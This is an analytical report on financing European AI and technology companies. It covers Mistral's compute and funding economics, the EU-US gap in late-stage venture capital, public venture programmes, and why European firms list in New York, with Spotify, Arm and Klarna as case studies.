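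Renting out capacity is becoming common among AI developers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Bets Big on AI, Signs Multi-Billion-Dollar Pact With Mistral* (2026). SpaceXAI rents entire data centres to Anthropic and still trains its own models. The Canadian developer Cohere sells sovereign AI without building data centres. It runs its models on its customers' existing cloud infrastructure, and its recurring revenue nearly quadrupled in a year to $240 million, according to Sacra's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*. Cohere needs less capital as a result, but it has no capacity of its own to train on or to sell to a company like Microsoft.

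Mistral's profits from renting out infrastructure will probably be too small to pay for frontier research soon. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year, including a normal return for investors. If Mistral rented out half a gigawatt at 15% above that cost, it would have about $640 million a year to spend on research. A follower with a tenth of OpenAI's research compute would need $2.5 billion in 2026, and much more by the time Mistral has half a gigawatt to rent out. On the same terms, Mistral's present 44 megawatts would yield only $56 million a year, even if it rented out every chip, leaving none for training. The margin could be higher while chips are scarce, but even at 30%, half a gigawatt would cover only about half of the $2.5 billion.

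For the next few years, equity and model sales will have to pay for most of Mistral's research, which will compete with the data centres for money and chips. Expanding to 200 megawatts would cost about $5.9 billion at Epoch AI's prices, more than the whole September round. If Mistral leases the buildings, as it does with Digital Realty, it must still find about $3.7 billion for servers and networks. Loans can cover much of that, but lenders will want Mistral to have long contracts with customers, and Mistral can't train on chips it has promised to Microsoft.

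Mistral hasn't said how much of its future computing capacity it will keep for training. That share would show better than any statement of purpose whether it is becoming mainly a company that trains models or one that rents out chips. A government that supports Mistral because it wants a frontier developer could make its funding or orders conditional on a minimum share for training. The Scaleup Europe Fund would have no such reason to insist on a minimum if renting chips to Microsoft proved more profitable than training models.

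## Why late-stage funding in Europe is thin, and what public money has changed

Manufacturers led Mistral's two largest rounds partly because few European funds can lead a round of that size. Growing companies across the EU face the same shortage, even though investment in European technology has recovered strongly. Atomico, a London venture firm, expects European start-ups to raise $81 billion in 2026, 62% more than in 2025 and the most since the record $94 billion of 2021. American start-ups raised $450 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *L'écart d'investissement dans les start-ups technologiques se creuse* (Saillofest, 2026). That was 7.4 times the European total for the same months, up from 3.4 times in 2017.

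### How big the gap is

Four funding rounds account for nearly all of this widening. *The start-up challenge in Europe* (Klement, 2026) lists the largest American rounds, which in 2026 were $122 billion for OpenAI, $65 billion and $30 billion for Anthropic, and $20 billion for xAI, a total of $237 billion. If Atomico counted them in full, all other American start-ups raised $213 billion, or 3.5 times as much as European ones, which is close to the 2017 ratio. Ordinary European technology companies are therefore about as far behind in funding as they were then, but a company that wants to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic is much further behind.

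European totals also make the EU look stronger than it is, because almost half the money goes to the UK, according to Euronews' *Which European countries are winning the tech funding race?* (2026). In the first half of 2026, British companies raised €18.7 billion, about three times as much as German (€6.3 billion) or French (€6.0 billion) companies, according to Tech.eu's *More capital, fewer deals* (2026). At the first-half rate, EU start-ups will raise roughly $40 billion this year, about 0.2% of the EU's GDP, while American start-ups raised about 1.4% of US GDP in nine months.

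A single company can also distort the figures. In November, Isomorphic Labs, a London drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, raised $5 billion. That was more than a third of the month's European tech funding, which Tech.eu's *European tech funding nearly doubles to €11.9B in November* (2026) put at €11.9 billion.

The funding gap opens as companies grow, according to European Investment Bank data. Fratto, Gatti and colleagues (2024), in *The scale-up gap*, studied companies that had been worth between $500 million and $10 billion at some point from 2013 to 2023. EU companies had raised about as much as San Francisco companies after five years, but only half as much after ten. Differences in industry or the business cycle did not explain this.

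*Europe's startup funding gap grows after the early rounds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the OECD found a similar pattern among about 190,000 start-ups founded in the EU and the US since 2000. Klement adds that the EU's ordinary growth companies, which raise at least $50 million, gain funding at about the same rate as American ones. The gap opens among future billion-dollar companies, five or six years after they start.

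The table combines Atomico's figures for 2026 with the European Investment Bank's for 2013–2023.

| Measure | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Venture investment, January–September 2026 | About $61 billion (including the UK) | $450 billion |
| Venture investment in scale-ups, as a share of GDP | 0.03% (EU) | 0.19% |
| New venture funds larger than $1 billion | 11 (EU) | 137 |
| Scale-up deals with a foreign lead or sole investor | 82% (EU) | 14% (San Francisco) |

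The last row covers the deals in which companies first reached a valuation of $500 million. "Foreign" may include investors from other EU countries, so the share that depended on American money could be much lower than 82%. London's share was 80%, even though its financial markets are deeper than those of any EU city.

More recent figures also show heavy dependence on foreign investors. Non-European investors supply 70% of late-stage money for European deep tech (companies built on new science or engineering), according to the *2026 European Deep Tech Report* (2026). Data from the research firm PitchBook, cited in Krudy's *Sequoia's London Exit Not a Sign US Investors Are Souring on Europe*, attribute 70% of all venture capital in European start-ups this year to American firms. That share seems too high for all stages combined, and PitchBook may have counted the full value of any round that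 included an American firm.

AI companies received 68% of the money in the same data. Tech.eu counted only €5.9 billion for AI in the first half of the year, less than a sixth of the total, presumably because it classifies AI companies that serve hospitals or banks under health or finance. Saillofest reports that among rounds of at least $100 million in strategic sectors, AI and computing companies raised 46% of the money and defence companies 12%. Large rounds in Europe are thus easiest to find in AI.

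### Why European savings rarely reach growth funds

*Stepping Up Venture Capital to Finance Innovation in Europe* (2024), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper by Nathaniel Arnold, Guillaume Claveres and Jan Frie, puts annual venture investment in the EU at about 0.3% of GDP over the previous decade, less than a third of the American level. It attributes the gap to a financial system built around banks, obstacles to investing across borders, and pension funds and insurers that put very little into venture capital.

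Most large EU countries have small pension funds because they pay pensions out of current contributions. If workers pay in €300 billion a year and pensioners receive €300 billion, nothing is left to invest. In a funded system, each worker's contributions buy investments that pay for that worker's own pension decades later. The Netherlands and Denmark have each saved more than a year's GDP this way, while Germany has saved less than a tenth of its annual GDP.

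EU households hold financial assets worth 2.3 times GDP, compared with more than five times in the US. In both places about a third is in insurance and pensions, or roughly 0.8 times GDP in the EU and 1.7 times in the US. European insurers and pension funds therefore have about half as much to invest relative to the economy.

Bigger pension funds would not be enough, though. The Dutch pension fund ABP manages roughly €500 billion and put €250 million, or 0.05% of its assets, into the Scaleup Europe Fund. Committing 1% would have paid for the whole €5 billion fund. Fratto and colleagues found that scale-ups in the Benelux countries had raised 60% less than those in San Francisco, while German ones had raised only 29% less. The national samples are small, but if a lack of pension savings were the main cause of the shortfall, Dutch companies should have done better than German ones.

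The EU's Solvency II rules, which mostly do not apply to pension funds, require an insurer to hold enough of its own capital to survive a severe fall in its investments. The standard formula applies a 49% loss to unlisted shares, so an insurer that puts €100 million in a growth fund must hold about €49 million of capital before adjustments. This falls to €22 million if the shares qualify as long-term investments.

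Suppose the insurer's owners want to earn 8 percentage points more on that capital than it would earn in safe bonds. The fund must then return an extra 3.9% a year to cover the cost of the higher requirement, or 1.8% to cover the lower one. That difference of about two points matters to an insurer comparing growth funds with property or corporate bonds. In practice the difference is smaller, because the formula gives credit for diversification.

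European households also keep 31% of their financial assets in cash and bank deposits, compared with 12% in the US. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Scaling needs scale*, EU households put almost twice as much into new savings as American ones. Americans still own far more in total, partly because their shares have risen in price. Banks rarely lend deposits to companies without profits or property.

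In November 2024 Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, estimated that up to €8 trillion would move into market investments if Europeans kept as small a share of their savings in deposits as Americans do. Most of it would go to listed shares and bonds, but 1% of €8 trillion is €80 billion, more than all European start-ups expect to raise this year.

European investors put large sums into private companies, but mostly into established ones. Private equity firms invested €189 billion in European buyouts in a single year, according to Tech.eu's *Invest Europe venture capital reaches second highest level on record* (2026). In a buyout, a fund takes over a mature company. Pension funds that avoid growth capital may therefore be avoiding the risk of young companies rather than private companies in general.

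National borders hinder companies more than funds. In a survey in the European Investment Bank's *Investment Report 2024/25*, 74% of the most innovative exporters said differences between national rules were an obstacle to business. A French software company that wants German customers may need new contracts, tax advice and licences, so it grows more slowly than an American company with a large home market. EU venture funds, by contrast, raise 37% of their capital from other EU countries and 43% from their own, according to Fratto and colleagues, though the origin was known for only a tenth of the capital.

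Past returns have also put investors off European venture capital. Ulrich Hege, Frédéric Palomino and Armin Schwienbacher found in *Venture Capital Performance* (2009) that American venture investments had performed significantly better than European ones. Returns have improved since then, but a pension fund that lost money in the 2000s may take a long time to invest in it again.

Investors also need exits, because they have no cash for the next fund until they sell. European exits were worth €16 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook's *Q1 2026 European Venture Report* (2026). KPMG (2026) counted $25.7 billion, or about €22 billion, of new investment in the same quarter. Investors therefore put in more than exits returned, and part of the €16 billion went to founders and staff.

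European companies that grow large are listed or sold about as often as their American peers. In the European Investment Bank's data, 25% of EU scale-ups had listed on a stock exchange and 26% had been sold, compared with 20% and 26% in San Francisco. Europe has few exits mainly because it has few such companies. It also lacks domestic buyers. The EU companies that spend most on research put only 2% of their takeover money into EU companies and 43% into American ones. AI start-ups may become a new group of buyers, as they had already bought 195 others in 2026 by early October, according to *AI startups drive Europe’s best funding quarter in four years* (Dina, 2026).

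### What has changed since 2024

The European Commission launched its Savings and Investments Union in March 2025 to move household savings from deposits into businesses. It wants member states to offer simple investment accounts with tax advantages and to enrol workers in supplementary pensions automatically. It also wants more uniform supervision of European financial markets. But pensions and taxes are mostly national matters, so the Commission can recommend but not require some of the measures that would help most.

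Those measures would also take many years to produce much growth capital. If 100 million workers each saved €1,000 a year in new pension funds, and the funds put 1% of that money into growth capital, companies would receive €1 billion a year. That is a third of Mistral's September round, and every growing company in the EU would have to share it. The annual amount would rise as the funds earned returns and workers saved more, but probably too slowly to help a company that needs several billion euros before 2030.

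The change for insurers comes sooner, in January 2027, when revised Solvency II rules make it easier for them to use the lower capital requirement for shares they intend to hold long term. This removes a good reason to avoid growth funds, though insurers still have to believe the funds will perform well.

Public money has more quickly increased the number of large funds. Since 2023, the European Tech Champions Initiative has helped create 15 mega-funds, more than the 11 funds of similar size that the EU gained in the previous decade. This comparison overstates the Initiative's effect, because some funds may miss their targets and some would have existed without it.

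Private investors moved in the opposite direction. European venture funds had their most constrained fundraising year on record in 2025, according to the *2025 Annual European Venture Report* (Rajan, 2026). Companies' funding rounds grew while local funds struggled to raise money, which suggests that foreign investors or industrial companies supplied much of the increase. Pavel Ermoline of the investment platform Moonfare told S&P Global (2026) that the gap in available capital between Europe and the US is beginning to close. The number of large public-backed funds supports this view, but private fundraising and the totals invested do not.

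The Jacques Delors Centre's *One fund to scale them all?* (2026) describes the Scaleup Europe Fund as a bridge until private venture capital grows stronger. If that growth depends on pension reform, public investors may have to keep funding scaleups for decades.

### Is capital missing, or are companies?

Many investors and public banks think that Europe has plenty of good companies that can't raise enough money. Atomico's *State of European Tech 2025* lists the shortage of growth capital among Europe's core problems. Others think that too few European companies have enough revenue to justify large funding rounds, and that investors would provide the money if more did. Atomico and the European Investment Bank would both have more money to invest if governments accepted the first view, so their data deserve more weight than their conclusions.

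The timing of the gap supports the first view. European companies keep up with American ones for about five years, then fall behind when they need rounds that few local funds can lead. Foreign investors don't fully make up for this shortage, because venture investors like to be near the companies they back. Tom Hussey of the American firm Brighton Park Capital told Krudy that his firm opened a London office after missing European deals because it lacked local staff. A company in Lisbon or Warsaw may be a good investment but fail to find a lead investor because investors in London and California haven't heard of it.

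But the number of EU companies falls relative to the US well before most of them need very large rounds. Fratto and colleagues counted about half as many small venture-backed companies in the EU as in the US. The EU had 15% as many companies worth $50–500 million, and 11% as many worth $500 million to $10 billion. Most of the relative decline therefore happens below a valuation of $500 million, whereas the new billion-euro funds mainly help companies near or above that level. Part of the decline may arise because investors value similar companies lower in the EU.

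Fratto and colleagues also cite Ambrosio and co-authors (2021), who estimated that raising EU venture investment to the American level, adjusted for GDP, would produce only 20% more scale-ups. If that is roughly right, something other than money accounts for most of the difference in scale-ups.

The OECD's working paper *Which start‑ups achieve scale?* suggests what that might be. European founders are about as inventive as American ones, but they are slower to turn inventions into products and have less access to experienced managers. EU companies took about a year and a half longer to reach scale after their first patent application. The paper also lists the depth of late-stage financing among the causes, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Financing Europe's Startups and Scale-ups* (2026) likewise attributes the problem to both poor conditions for growing a company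 and thin capital markets. Svenskt Näringsliv is the main Swedish business federation, and its members would benefit from looser rules.

Another finding is that EU scale-ups with a foreign investor raised money no faster than those with a European one. This doesn't rule out a shortage of capital. If European investors were holding companies back, those with American backers should have raised money faster, but the sample contains only companies that eventually reached a valuation of $500 million. It leaves out any company that failed because it couldn't find a lead investor.

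For strong AI companies, the evidence favours the second view. American funds readily led rounds at Mistral and Black Forest Labs, and AMI Labs raised its billion before it had a product to sell. Investors also valued Mistral at about the same multiple of revenue as Anthropic, whereas they could have demanded a low price if capital were scarce for such companies. At that multiple, about 24, a company needs roughly €830 million in revenue to raise €3 billion by selling 15% of its shares. Mistral expects to reach about that level only at the end of 2026, and probably no other EU developer is close.

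Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had such revenue when it raised its first billions. In autumn 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google up to $2 billion. Mistral raised €385 million in its Series A that December. Anthropic was two years older, but it also had rich cloud companies nearby that wanted a customer for their chips. Europe has no cloud company of that size. ASML and Samsung later played a similar role for Mistral on a smaller scale.

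This suggests that the hardest money for a frontier developer to raise is an investment of several billion while it has little revenue. Growth funds rarely make such investments anywhere, and an industrial company with a business reason to invest is a more likely source. FEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank with ties to the European social democrats, proposes using state-owned companies to supply capital for growing firms. Europe's state-owned energy and telecommunications companies could do this, but their managers know much less about AI than Google's did, and politicians could easily press them to back a champion.

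More European growth capital would still change who owns the successful companies. In the European Investment Bank's data, foreign buyers acquired more than 60% of the EU scale-ups that were sold, and companies with foreign investors were more likely to be sold to a foreign buyer. Stefan Weik and Reiner Braun (2021) estimate that about one in ten early American investments led the company to move abroad. American investors may prefer companies that already planned to move to the US or sell there, in which case European money would keep fewer companies in Europe than these figures suggest.

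Foreign money is also less certain in a downturn. European start-ups raised $94 billion in 2021 but only about $50 billion in 2025. The American venture firms Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz have closed their London offices, though both say they will keep investing in Europe.

### What public venture money has achieved

Public investors already play a large part in European venture capital. According to Fratto and colleagues, the European Investment Fund has supplied 10–15% of the money that European venture funds raise, and it supports 40–50% of venture-backed start-ups in a typical year. The gap with the US has persisted, though it might have been wider without this money. Fratto and colleagues write that "public sector intervention works", but their employer is the bank that owns most of the fund.

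The best-known independent evidence is *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (2015) by James Brander, Qianqian Du and Thomas Hellmann, which covers about 20,000 companies in 25 countries that raised venture capital between 2000 and 2008. Companies with both public and private venture investors raised more money than those with only private ones, and much more than those with only public ones. Companies with both were also more likely to list on a stock exchange or find a buyer, mostly because they had raised more.

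Public money could have produced this result without making a difference, if it went to companies that private investors already liked. To check whether it was replacing private money, Brander and co-authors also compared whole markets. Markets with more public venture capital had more funded companies and more money per company, which suggests that public funds mostly added to private investment. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because governments may also expand their funds where technology is booming.

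The balance of public and private money seems to matter. An earlier version of the study, from 2010, found that companies with a moderate share of public venture money did better than those with only private venture money, while companies with a large public share did worse. The OECD's *Maintain a diverse funding environment* (2025) also describes government venture capital as effective when it invests alongside private funds. The Scaleup Europe Fund follows this advice closely, with a private manager and a fifth of its target size coming from the Commission.

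In *How do non-equity instruments shape the financing paths of academic start-ups?*, Berger, Dechezleprêtre and Kirpichev (2026) found that public venture capital gave no significant support to university start-ups, which tended to use grants and other non-equity money instead. These start-ups benefited more from programmes that also taught business skills and introduced them to investors.

In *Boulevard of Broken Dreams* (2009), Josh Lerner of Harvard describes many government programmes that failed because they were too small to matter, or so large that they pushed out private investors. *The Dance Between Government and Private Investors* (2021), which he wrote with Jessica Bai, Shai Bernstein and Abhishek Dev, covers 755 public programmes with a combined 2019 budget of $156 billion, about as much as venture funds invested worldwide that year. Governments tended to spend more where private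 venture capital was already active, and many relied on private investors to help choose companies. Such programmes can strengthen an existing market, but they are weaker evidence that governments can create one where private investors see few companies worth funding.

The European Court of Auditors was less positive in *Centrally managed EU interventions for venture capital* (2019). It found that the Commission had increased its spending without fully assessing how much money the market needed or could absorb, and had little evidence of what two decades of support had achieved. With so little evidence, it is hard to know whether a larger programme would produce larger benefits.

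Slow decisions caused more direct harm at the European Innovation Council Fund. Companies that won support in 2021 expected the fund to buy their shares within months. But the Commission decided that it should not manage such investments itself and brought in an outside manager. Many companies waited until late 2022 or later, and some had to find emergency loans. Such a delay would be worse for an AI developer, since at Anthropic's rate of growth, an investment that arrives a year late is only a quarter as large relative to the leader's spending. The Commission seems to have learned from this, as the Scaleup Europe Fund had a private manager from the start.

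### France's Tibi initiative

France tried to create growth investors without putting much public money into them. In 2019 the economist Philippe Tibi told the government that French insurers and other institutions had ample savings but few large technology funds to invest in. The government persuaded them to pledge about €6 billion by the end of 2022 and another €7 billion for 2023–2026. It accredits funds that meet conditions such as having an investment team in France, and each institution chooses which of those funds to invest in. The pledges cover both growth funds and funds that buy listed technology shares, so only part of the money goes to young companies.

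The initiative probably helped French fund managers to grow, since a manager backed by several insurers can more easily attract other investors. Nobody knows how much of the money was additional, because insurers could count investments they would have made anyway. Paris was the leading European city for deep-tech venture funding in 2025, with $3.0 billion against London's $2.2 billion, according to the *2026 European Deep Tech Report*. But if the Paris figure includes Mistral's Series C of about $2 billion, that round accounts for two-thirds of the total, and most of the round came from ASML.

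Mistral is a harder test of the Tibi initiative, which was already in place when the company raised its first round. Mistral was the most promising AI start-up in France, yet no French fund led any of its five rounds. The initiative may have given France more funds that can invest €50 million in a software company, but not one that could lead a round for a frontier developer.

### Companies that need billions

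Most of what researchers know about public venture capital comes from companies much smaller than frontier AI developers. In the European Investment Bank's data, San Francisco scale-ups raised an average of less than $700 million in their first ten years and EU scale-ups raised about half that, while Mistral raised $3.5 billion in one round.

In the study by Brander and co-authors, public investors helped mainly by increasing the total a company could raise. If a start-up has €10 million from private funds, another €5 million from a public fund lets it hire 50% more people. The Commission provided only about 2% of Mistral's September round, which cannot have made much difference to what Mistral could buy. A public investor can also help by showing others that it has examined the company and approves. That is valuable to an unknown start-up, but hardly to one that already has ASML and Nvidia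 as shareholders.

The finding about private co-investors should carry over better to frontier developers. An official who overpays for a small company wastes a few million euros, but overpaying for a frontier developer could waste billions. A private investor with its own money at stake is therefore an even more useful check on the price.

Averages over thousands of companies are also a poor guide to what public support will do for a single one. A programme of 1,000 small investments can succeed even if most of them fail, and researchers can compare the companies it funded with similar ones that got no help. The EU has only one company like Mistral, so nobody will be able to make that comparison to see how it would have done without public support.

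Public money could help a large developer most when private investors withdraw. Late in 2026 the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by more than 5% in a day, and a longer fall could make billion-euro rounds impossible to raise. A developer that must pay for chips every month could then run out of cash within a year, however good its models were. The Scaleup Europe Fund could use its remaining money to keep such a company going, but it limits how much it invests in any one company. A national government could invest more, but EU rules would usually require private investors to buy on the same terms, and there might be none willing to do so in a crisis.

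## Why European technology firms list in the United States

Developers that need more money than private investors will provide can sell shares on a stock exchange, as Anthropic did in November 2026. A listing also lets growth funds turn their shares into cash. Several of the best-known companies founded in Europe, including the music service Spotify, the chip designer Arm and the payments company Klarna, have listed in New York rather than at home.

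For a company that needs large sums repeatedly, the main benefit of a listing is speed. Its shares already have a market price, so it can sell new ones within days instead of negotiating a private round for months. But the price may be low when the company needs money, and it must then sell a larger stake to raise the same sum. A private company that has lost value faces the same problem at its next round, but a listed company's customers, lenders and staff can follow the fall in its share price daily.

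A growth fund usually can't sell its shares on the first day of trading. Early investors normally promise to keep their shares for about six months, so that a rush of sales doesn't depress the price, and a fund with a large stake may need many more months to sell it. The fund therefore cares about the share price and trading volume long after the listing.

### Do American investors pay more?

The best-known evidence that foreign companies whose shares also trade in the US are valued more highly is more than twenty years old. *Why are foreign firms listed in the US worth more?* (Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, 2004) compared such companies with others from the same countries, using Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. At the end of 1997, q was 16.5% higher for the companies with shares trading in the US, and 37% higher for those on the major American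 exchanges.

A premium that large would matter to a developer because it could raise the same money by selling a smaller share of itself. If investors value the company at €20 billion before it sells €3 billion of new shares, the buyers get 13% of it. If they value it 37% higher, at €27.4 billion, the buyers get just under 10%. After five sales in the same proportions, the original owners would have 59% of the company at the higher valuations, instead of 50%.

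The usual explanation is that American rules make it harder for controlling owners to enrich themselves at other shareholders' expense, so outsiders will pay more for shares. NBER's *Why Are Foreign Firms Listed In The U.S. Worth More?* (2002) describes the puzzle of why fewer than 10% of large foreign companies had listed in the US. The same rules could also explain this, if owners who benefit from looser rules stay at home and those who need outside money to grow accept the stricter ones.

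Companies that list in the US may have been different before they listed. When researchers accounted for how highly investors had valued each company beforehand, the valuation premium for listing abroad disappeared. In *Internationalization and the Evolution of Corporate Valuation* (2008), Juan Carlos Gozzi, Ross Levine and Sergio Schmukler followed about 9,000 companies and found that valuations rose in the year before companies turned to foreign markets and in the year they did so, then fell sharply in the next. Companies seem to list abroad when investors are already enthusiastic about them.

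American rules also became more expensive to follow after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened financial controls following several accounting scandals. *Long-Term Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Cross-Listing Premia* estimates that the law reduced the average premium by around 10%, using foreign companies that the law didn't cover as a comparison.

More recent work by the original researchers, Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, is more favorable to listing in New York. In *The US Equity Valuation Premium, Globalization, and Climate Change Risks* (2020), they found that American companies had higher valuations than comparable foreign companies listed only outside the US, but not higher than foreign companies that also listed in the US. The American advantage over companies from developed countries had widened by 36%, although one would expect global markets to shrink it. A US listing may close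 the valuation gap, or American investors may attract the foreign companies that investors everywhere value most.

The premium for an EU developer would probably be far below 37%. French and German law already protect small shareholders fairly well, and private investors valued Mistral at about the same multiple of revenue as Anthropic. Most of this research covers companies that trade both at home and in the US. ASML, Mistral's largest shareholder, has been listed in Amsterdam and New York for three decades. So even if the premium is real, a company may be able to get it while keeping a European listing.

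### Trading, analysts and index funds

New York's clearest advantage is the amount of trading. According to Google Finance, investors traded an average of 1.55 million Spotify shares a day in late September, worth about $770 million. A fund that kept its sales to a tenth of daily trading, to avoid pushing the price down, could sell a $1 billion stake in 13 trading days. If investors traded only $50 million of the shares a day, the fund would need 200 trading days, or most of a year.

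According to Bird & Bird's *Decoding the EU Directive on Multiple Voting Rights*, the EU's many exchanges and their different national rules restrict liquidity, particularly for smaller companies with mostly local investors. This is less of a problem for very large companies such as ASML, whose shares trade heavily in Amsterdam.

Companies also raise more money on European exchanges than the exchanges' reputation suggests. New listings raised $51.1 billion on EU exchanges and $74.2 billion on American ones in 2025, according to PitchBook figures in EQT's *€1.2tn*. Mistral's September round would have been about 7% of the EU total, a large but conceivable share for one company. Anthropic's public offering of $93.5 billion was bigger than either total.

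Specialist analysts matter more for an AI developer than for most companies, because investors can't value it from past profits. *ADRs, Analysts, and Accuracy* (Lang, Lins and Miller, 2003) found that foreign companies with a US listing had more analysts following them and more accurate forecasts. But investors can also overlook a company among larger ones. Bjørn Sibbern, who heads the group that runs the Swiss stock exchange, warned that European companies that perform badly in the US end up "a little bit forgotten in a big ocean" (Mayo Cerqueiro and Stamm, in *Europe's tech exodus drained US$1.4 tril in value, study shows*). Sibbern has an interest in saying this, because he competes with New York for listings, but Klarna's experience suggests the risk is real.

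Index funds are a weaker reason to list in the United States. They must buy the shares in the index they track, so joining a popular index brings automatic demand. But the S&P 500, the index tracked by the most money, is meant for American companies, and a foreign company doesn't qualify just by listing in New York. Joining it also raises a company's share price less than it used to. *The Disappearing Index Effect* (Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon, 2022) found that newly added shares gained an average of 7.4% in the 1990s and less than 1% in the 2010s.

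### Control, staff and customers

Founders who keep selling shares can stay in control if their own shares carry extra votes. For example, founders who own 10% of a company have 52.6% of the votes if each of their shares has ten votes and every other share has one. American exchanges have long accepted such structures, and Anthropic's founders also kept a majority of votes on most questions.

Founders no longer have to leave the EU to get shares with multiple votes. Germany allowed these shares again in late 2023, and France has let newly listed companies issue them since 2024, though on the main markets they expire after a number of years. Spotify's founders got their additional votes under Luxembourg law while the company's shares traded in New York, so the place of incorporation can matter as much as the exchange.

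Technology companies pay part of their staff's wages in shares or options, and a listing lets employees sell them. American recruits may prefer shares that trade in dollars on an exchange they know. There is little good evidence on how much this helps recruitment, and a falling share price quickly removes the benefit. An employee who received $200,000 of Klarna shares at the listing price would have had about $63,000 a year later. The choice of exchange also does not affect the tax problem that Mistral complains about, because an engineer in Berlin pays German tax on options wherever the shares trade.

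American customers are a better reason for European technology firms to list in the United States. In *The Geography of Equity Listing* (2002), Marco Pagano, Ailsa Röell and Josef Zechner studied European companies that listed abroad between 1986 and 1997. Those that chose the US were mostly fast-growing high-tech or export-oriented companies, while those that chose another European country did not grow unusually quickly. A US listing may have helped the first group win American customers, or these companies may have listed there because they already had some.

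Mistral's position is different because many of its customers want a European supplier. Laura Fruehauf of the law firm Freshfields told Mayo Cerqueiro and Stamm that being labelled a European champion can be a competitive advantage in defence and AI. A company that markets itself as independent of America might weaken that appeal by listing only in New York.

### Spotify, Arm and Klarna

The three best-known recent cases had very different results.

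| Company | Listing | Price at listing | Later price | Change | New money for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | New York Stock Exchange, April 2018 | $132 (reference price) | $497.51, September 2026 | +277% | None |
| Arm | Nasdaq, September 2023 | $51 | $180.03, November 2026 | +253% | None |
| Klarna | New York Stock Exchange, September 2025 | $40 | $12.52, September 2026 | −69% | About $222 million |

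Spotify used a direct listing, in which existing shareholders sell on the exchange and the company issues no new shares. Investors who bought at the first-day closing price of $149 had more than tripled their money by September 2026. The S&P 500 nearly tripled over the same period, so Spotify's return was good but not exceptional.

Arm was a London-listed company until the Japanese group SoftBank bought it in 2016. SoftBank later sold about a tenth of it on Nasdaq, and Arm was worth $65 billion at the end of the first day of trading (Stock Analysis, 2026, *Arm Holdings plc (ARM)*). Arm's plan to make its own chips excited investors in 2026, and by early June the shares had risen 277% since January (Wittenstein, 2026, *Arm’s US$218 bil leap makes it one of market’s priciest stocks*). They peaked at $452.70 and then lost 60% of their value, but in November they still traded at 210 times the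 past year's earnings (Moadel, 2026, *Arm Just Dropped 21% in a Month*). A 1% stake was worth about $4.8 billion at the peak and $1.9 billion in November, so a growth fund's return may depend more on when it sells than on where the company lists.

Klarna's offering was 20 times oversubscribed, and the shares rose 15% on the first day, to $45.82. *Klarna IPO* (Archer, 2026) puts the total raised at $1.37 billion, at a valuation of $15.1 billion. City AM's *Buy now, sell-off later* gives $222 million, which is the part that went to Klarna itself. Selling shareholders received the rest. Bloomberg's *Klarna Sinks Below IPO Price as Fintech Competition Heats Up* (2025) puts the total at $1.58 billion, probably because it includes extra shares that the banks had an option to sell.

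Klarna's shares were below $40 within weeks of listing. After six months, about when early investors are normally free to sell, they were at about $14, and City AM calculated that the fall could have pushed Klarna out of London's FTSE 100 index if it had listed there. Klarna's troubles came mainly from its business. In *Klarna Falls 3% as Selling Persists Weeks After Its Guidance Cut*, Moadel cites a weaker outlook, soft conditions in Germany and heavy investment. A listing in Stockholm or London would not have prevented these problems, but the large American market didn't protect Klarna from them either.

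These companies raised hardly any new money when they listed, so their listings are evidence that New York gives investors an exit, but much weaker evidence that it finances European companies. Anthropic received nearly all the proceeds of its offering, so it is a closer comparison for a developer that has to buy compute.

The table includes no EU frontier developer because none is listed. Mistral, AMI Labs and Black Forest Labs are private, although Mensch said in January 2025 that Mistral planned to list eventually. In early 2026, there were signs that other technology companies were starting to favor European listings. The payments company SumUp was exploring a European listing after considering the US, and the cryptocurrency broker Bitpanda had chosen Frankfurt for a possible listing.

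### The €700 billion that left Europe

EQT, which manages the Scaleup Europe Fund, estimates that technology companies worth more than €700 billion left Europe between 2014 and 2025. With the consultancy McKinsey, it added up the value of the 37 largest purchases of European technology companies by non-European buyers and the 25 largest companies that listed outside Europe. EQT values the same companies today at more than €1.2 trillion and describes both figures as conservative.

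In *If You're Building Something Extraordinary in Europe*, Sinding cites the €700 billion estimate as evidence that promising companies had "no choice" but to seek capital elsewhere. The estimate doesn't establish this, because Spotify wasn't raising capital when it listed, and SoftBank sold its Arm shares for its own benefit. The estimate also includes the UK, so some of the largest departures, such as Arm and Google DeepMind, were beyond the reach of EU policy after Brexit.

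Europe also didn't lose €700 billion in the ordinary sense, because when a foreign company buys a European one, the sellers receive money they can invest in new European companies. EQT also doesn't subtract the value of the foreign companies that Europeans bought. The later growth to €1.2 trillion is a better measure of what European owners missed, but some of that growth came from the new owners' money. Victor Englesson of EQT says DeepMind alone could be worth close to a trillion dollars today, though it is hard to see how it would have reached that value without Google's computers.

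EQT has an interest in the figure too. When it published the study in March 2026, it was competing to manage the Scaleup Europe Fund. Mayo Cerqueiro and Stamm point out that EQT had itself sold the Swedish AI company Sana to the American company Workday for $1.1 billion, and was considering listing another of its companies in New York.

The estimate mixes foreign listings with foreign ownership, and people often confuse both with moving headquarters. Any one of these can happen without the others.

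| Company | Where the shares trade | Headquarters | Main owner or largest shareholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | New York | Legally Luxembourg, offices in Stockholm | Founders have most of the votes |
| Arm | New York | Cambridge, UK | SoftBank (Japan) |
| Klarna | New York | Parent company in London, founded in Stockholm | Sequoia (US) |
| Google DeepMind | Only through its parent | London | Alphabet (US) |
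| Mistral | Nowhere yet | Paris | ASML (Netherlands) |

It can be hard to tell where a European technology firm is headquartered. AP's *Spotify* (2025) calls the company Luxembourg-based, while Morningstar's *Spotify Technology SA* gives an address in Stockholm. *Klarna Group PLC (KLAR)* places Klarna's parent in London and lists Sequoia's stake at 14.5%, which is large but far from controlling.

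Moving the headquarters usually matters most for jobs, tax and the laws a company must obey. Nearly 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved theirs abroad, mostly to the US, according to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on EU competitiveness. Foreign owners receive a share of the profits and, if their stake is large enough, choose the managers. A US listing alone changes less. Listing in New York would not make Mistral's models American, though it would subject the company to American disclosure rules and shareholder lawsuits.

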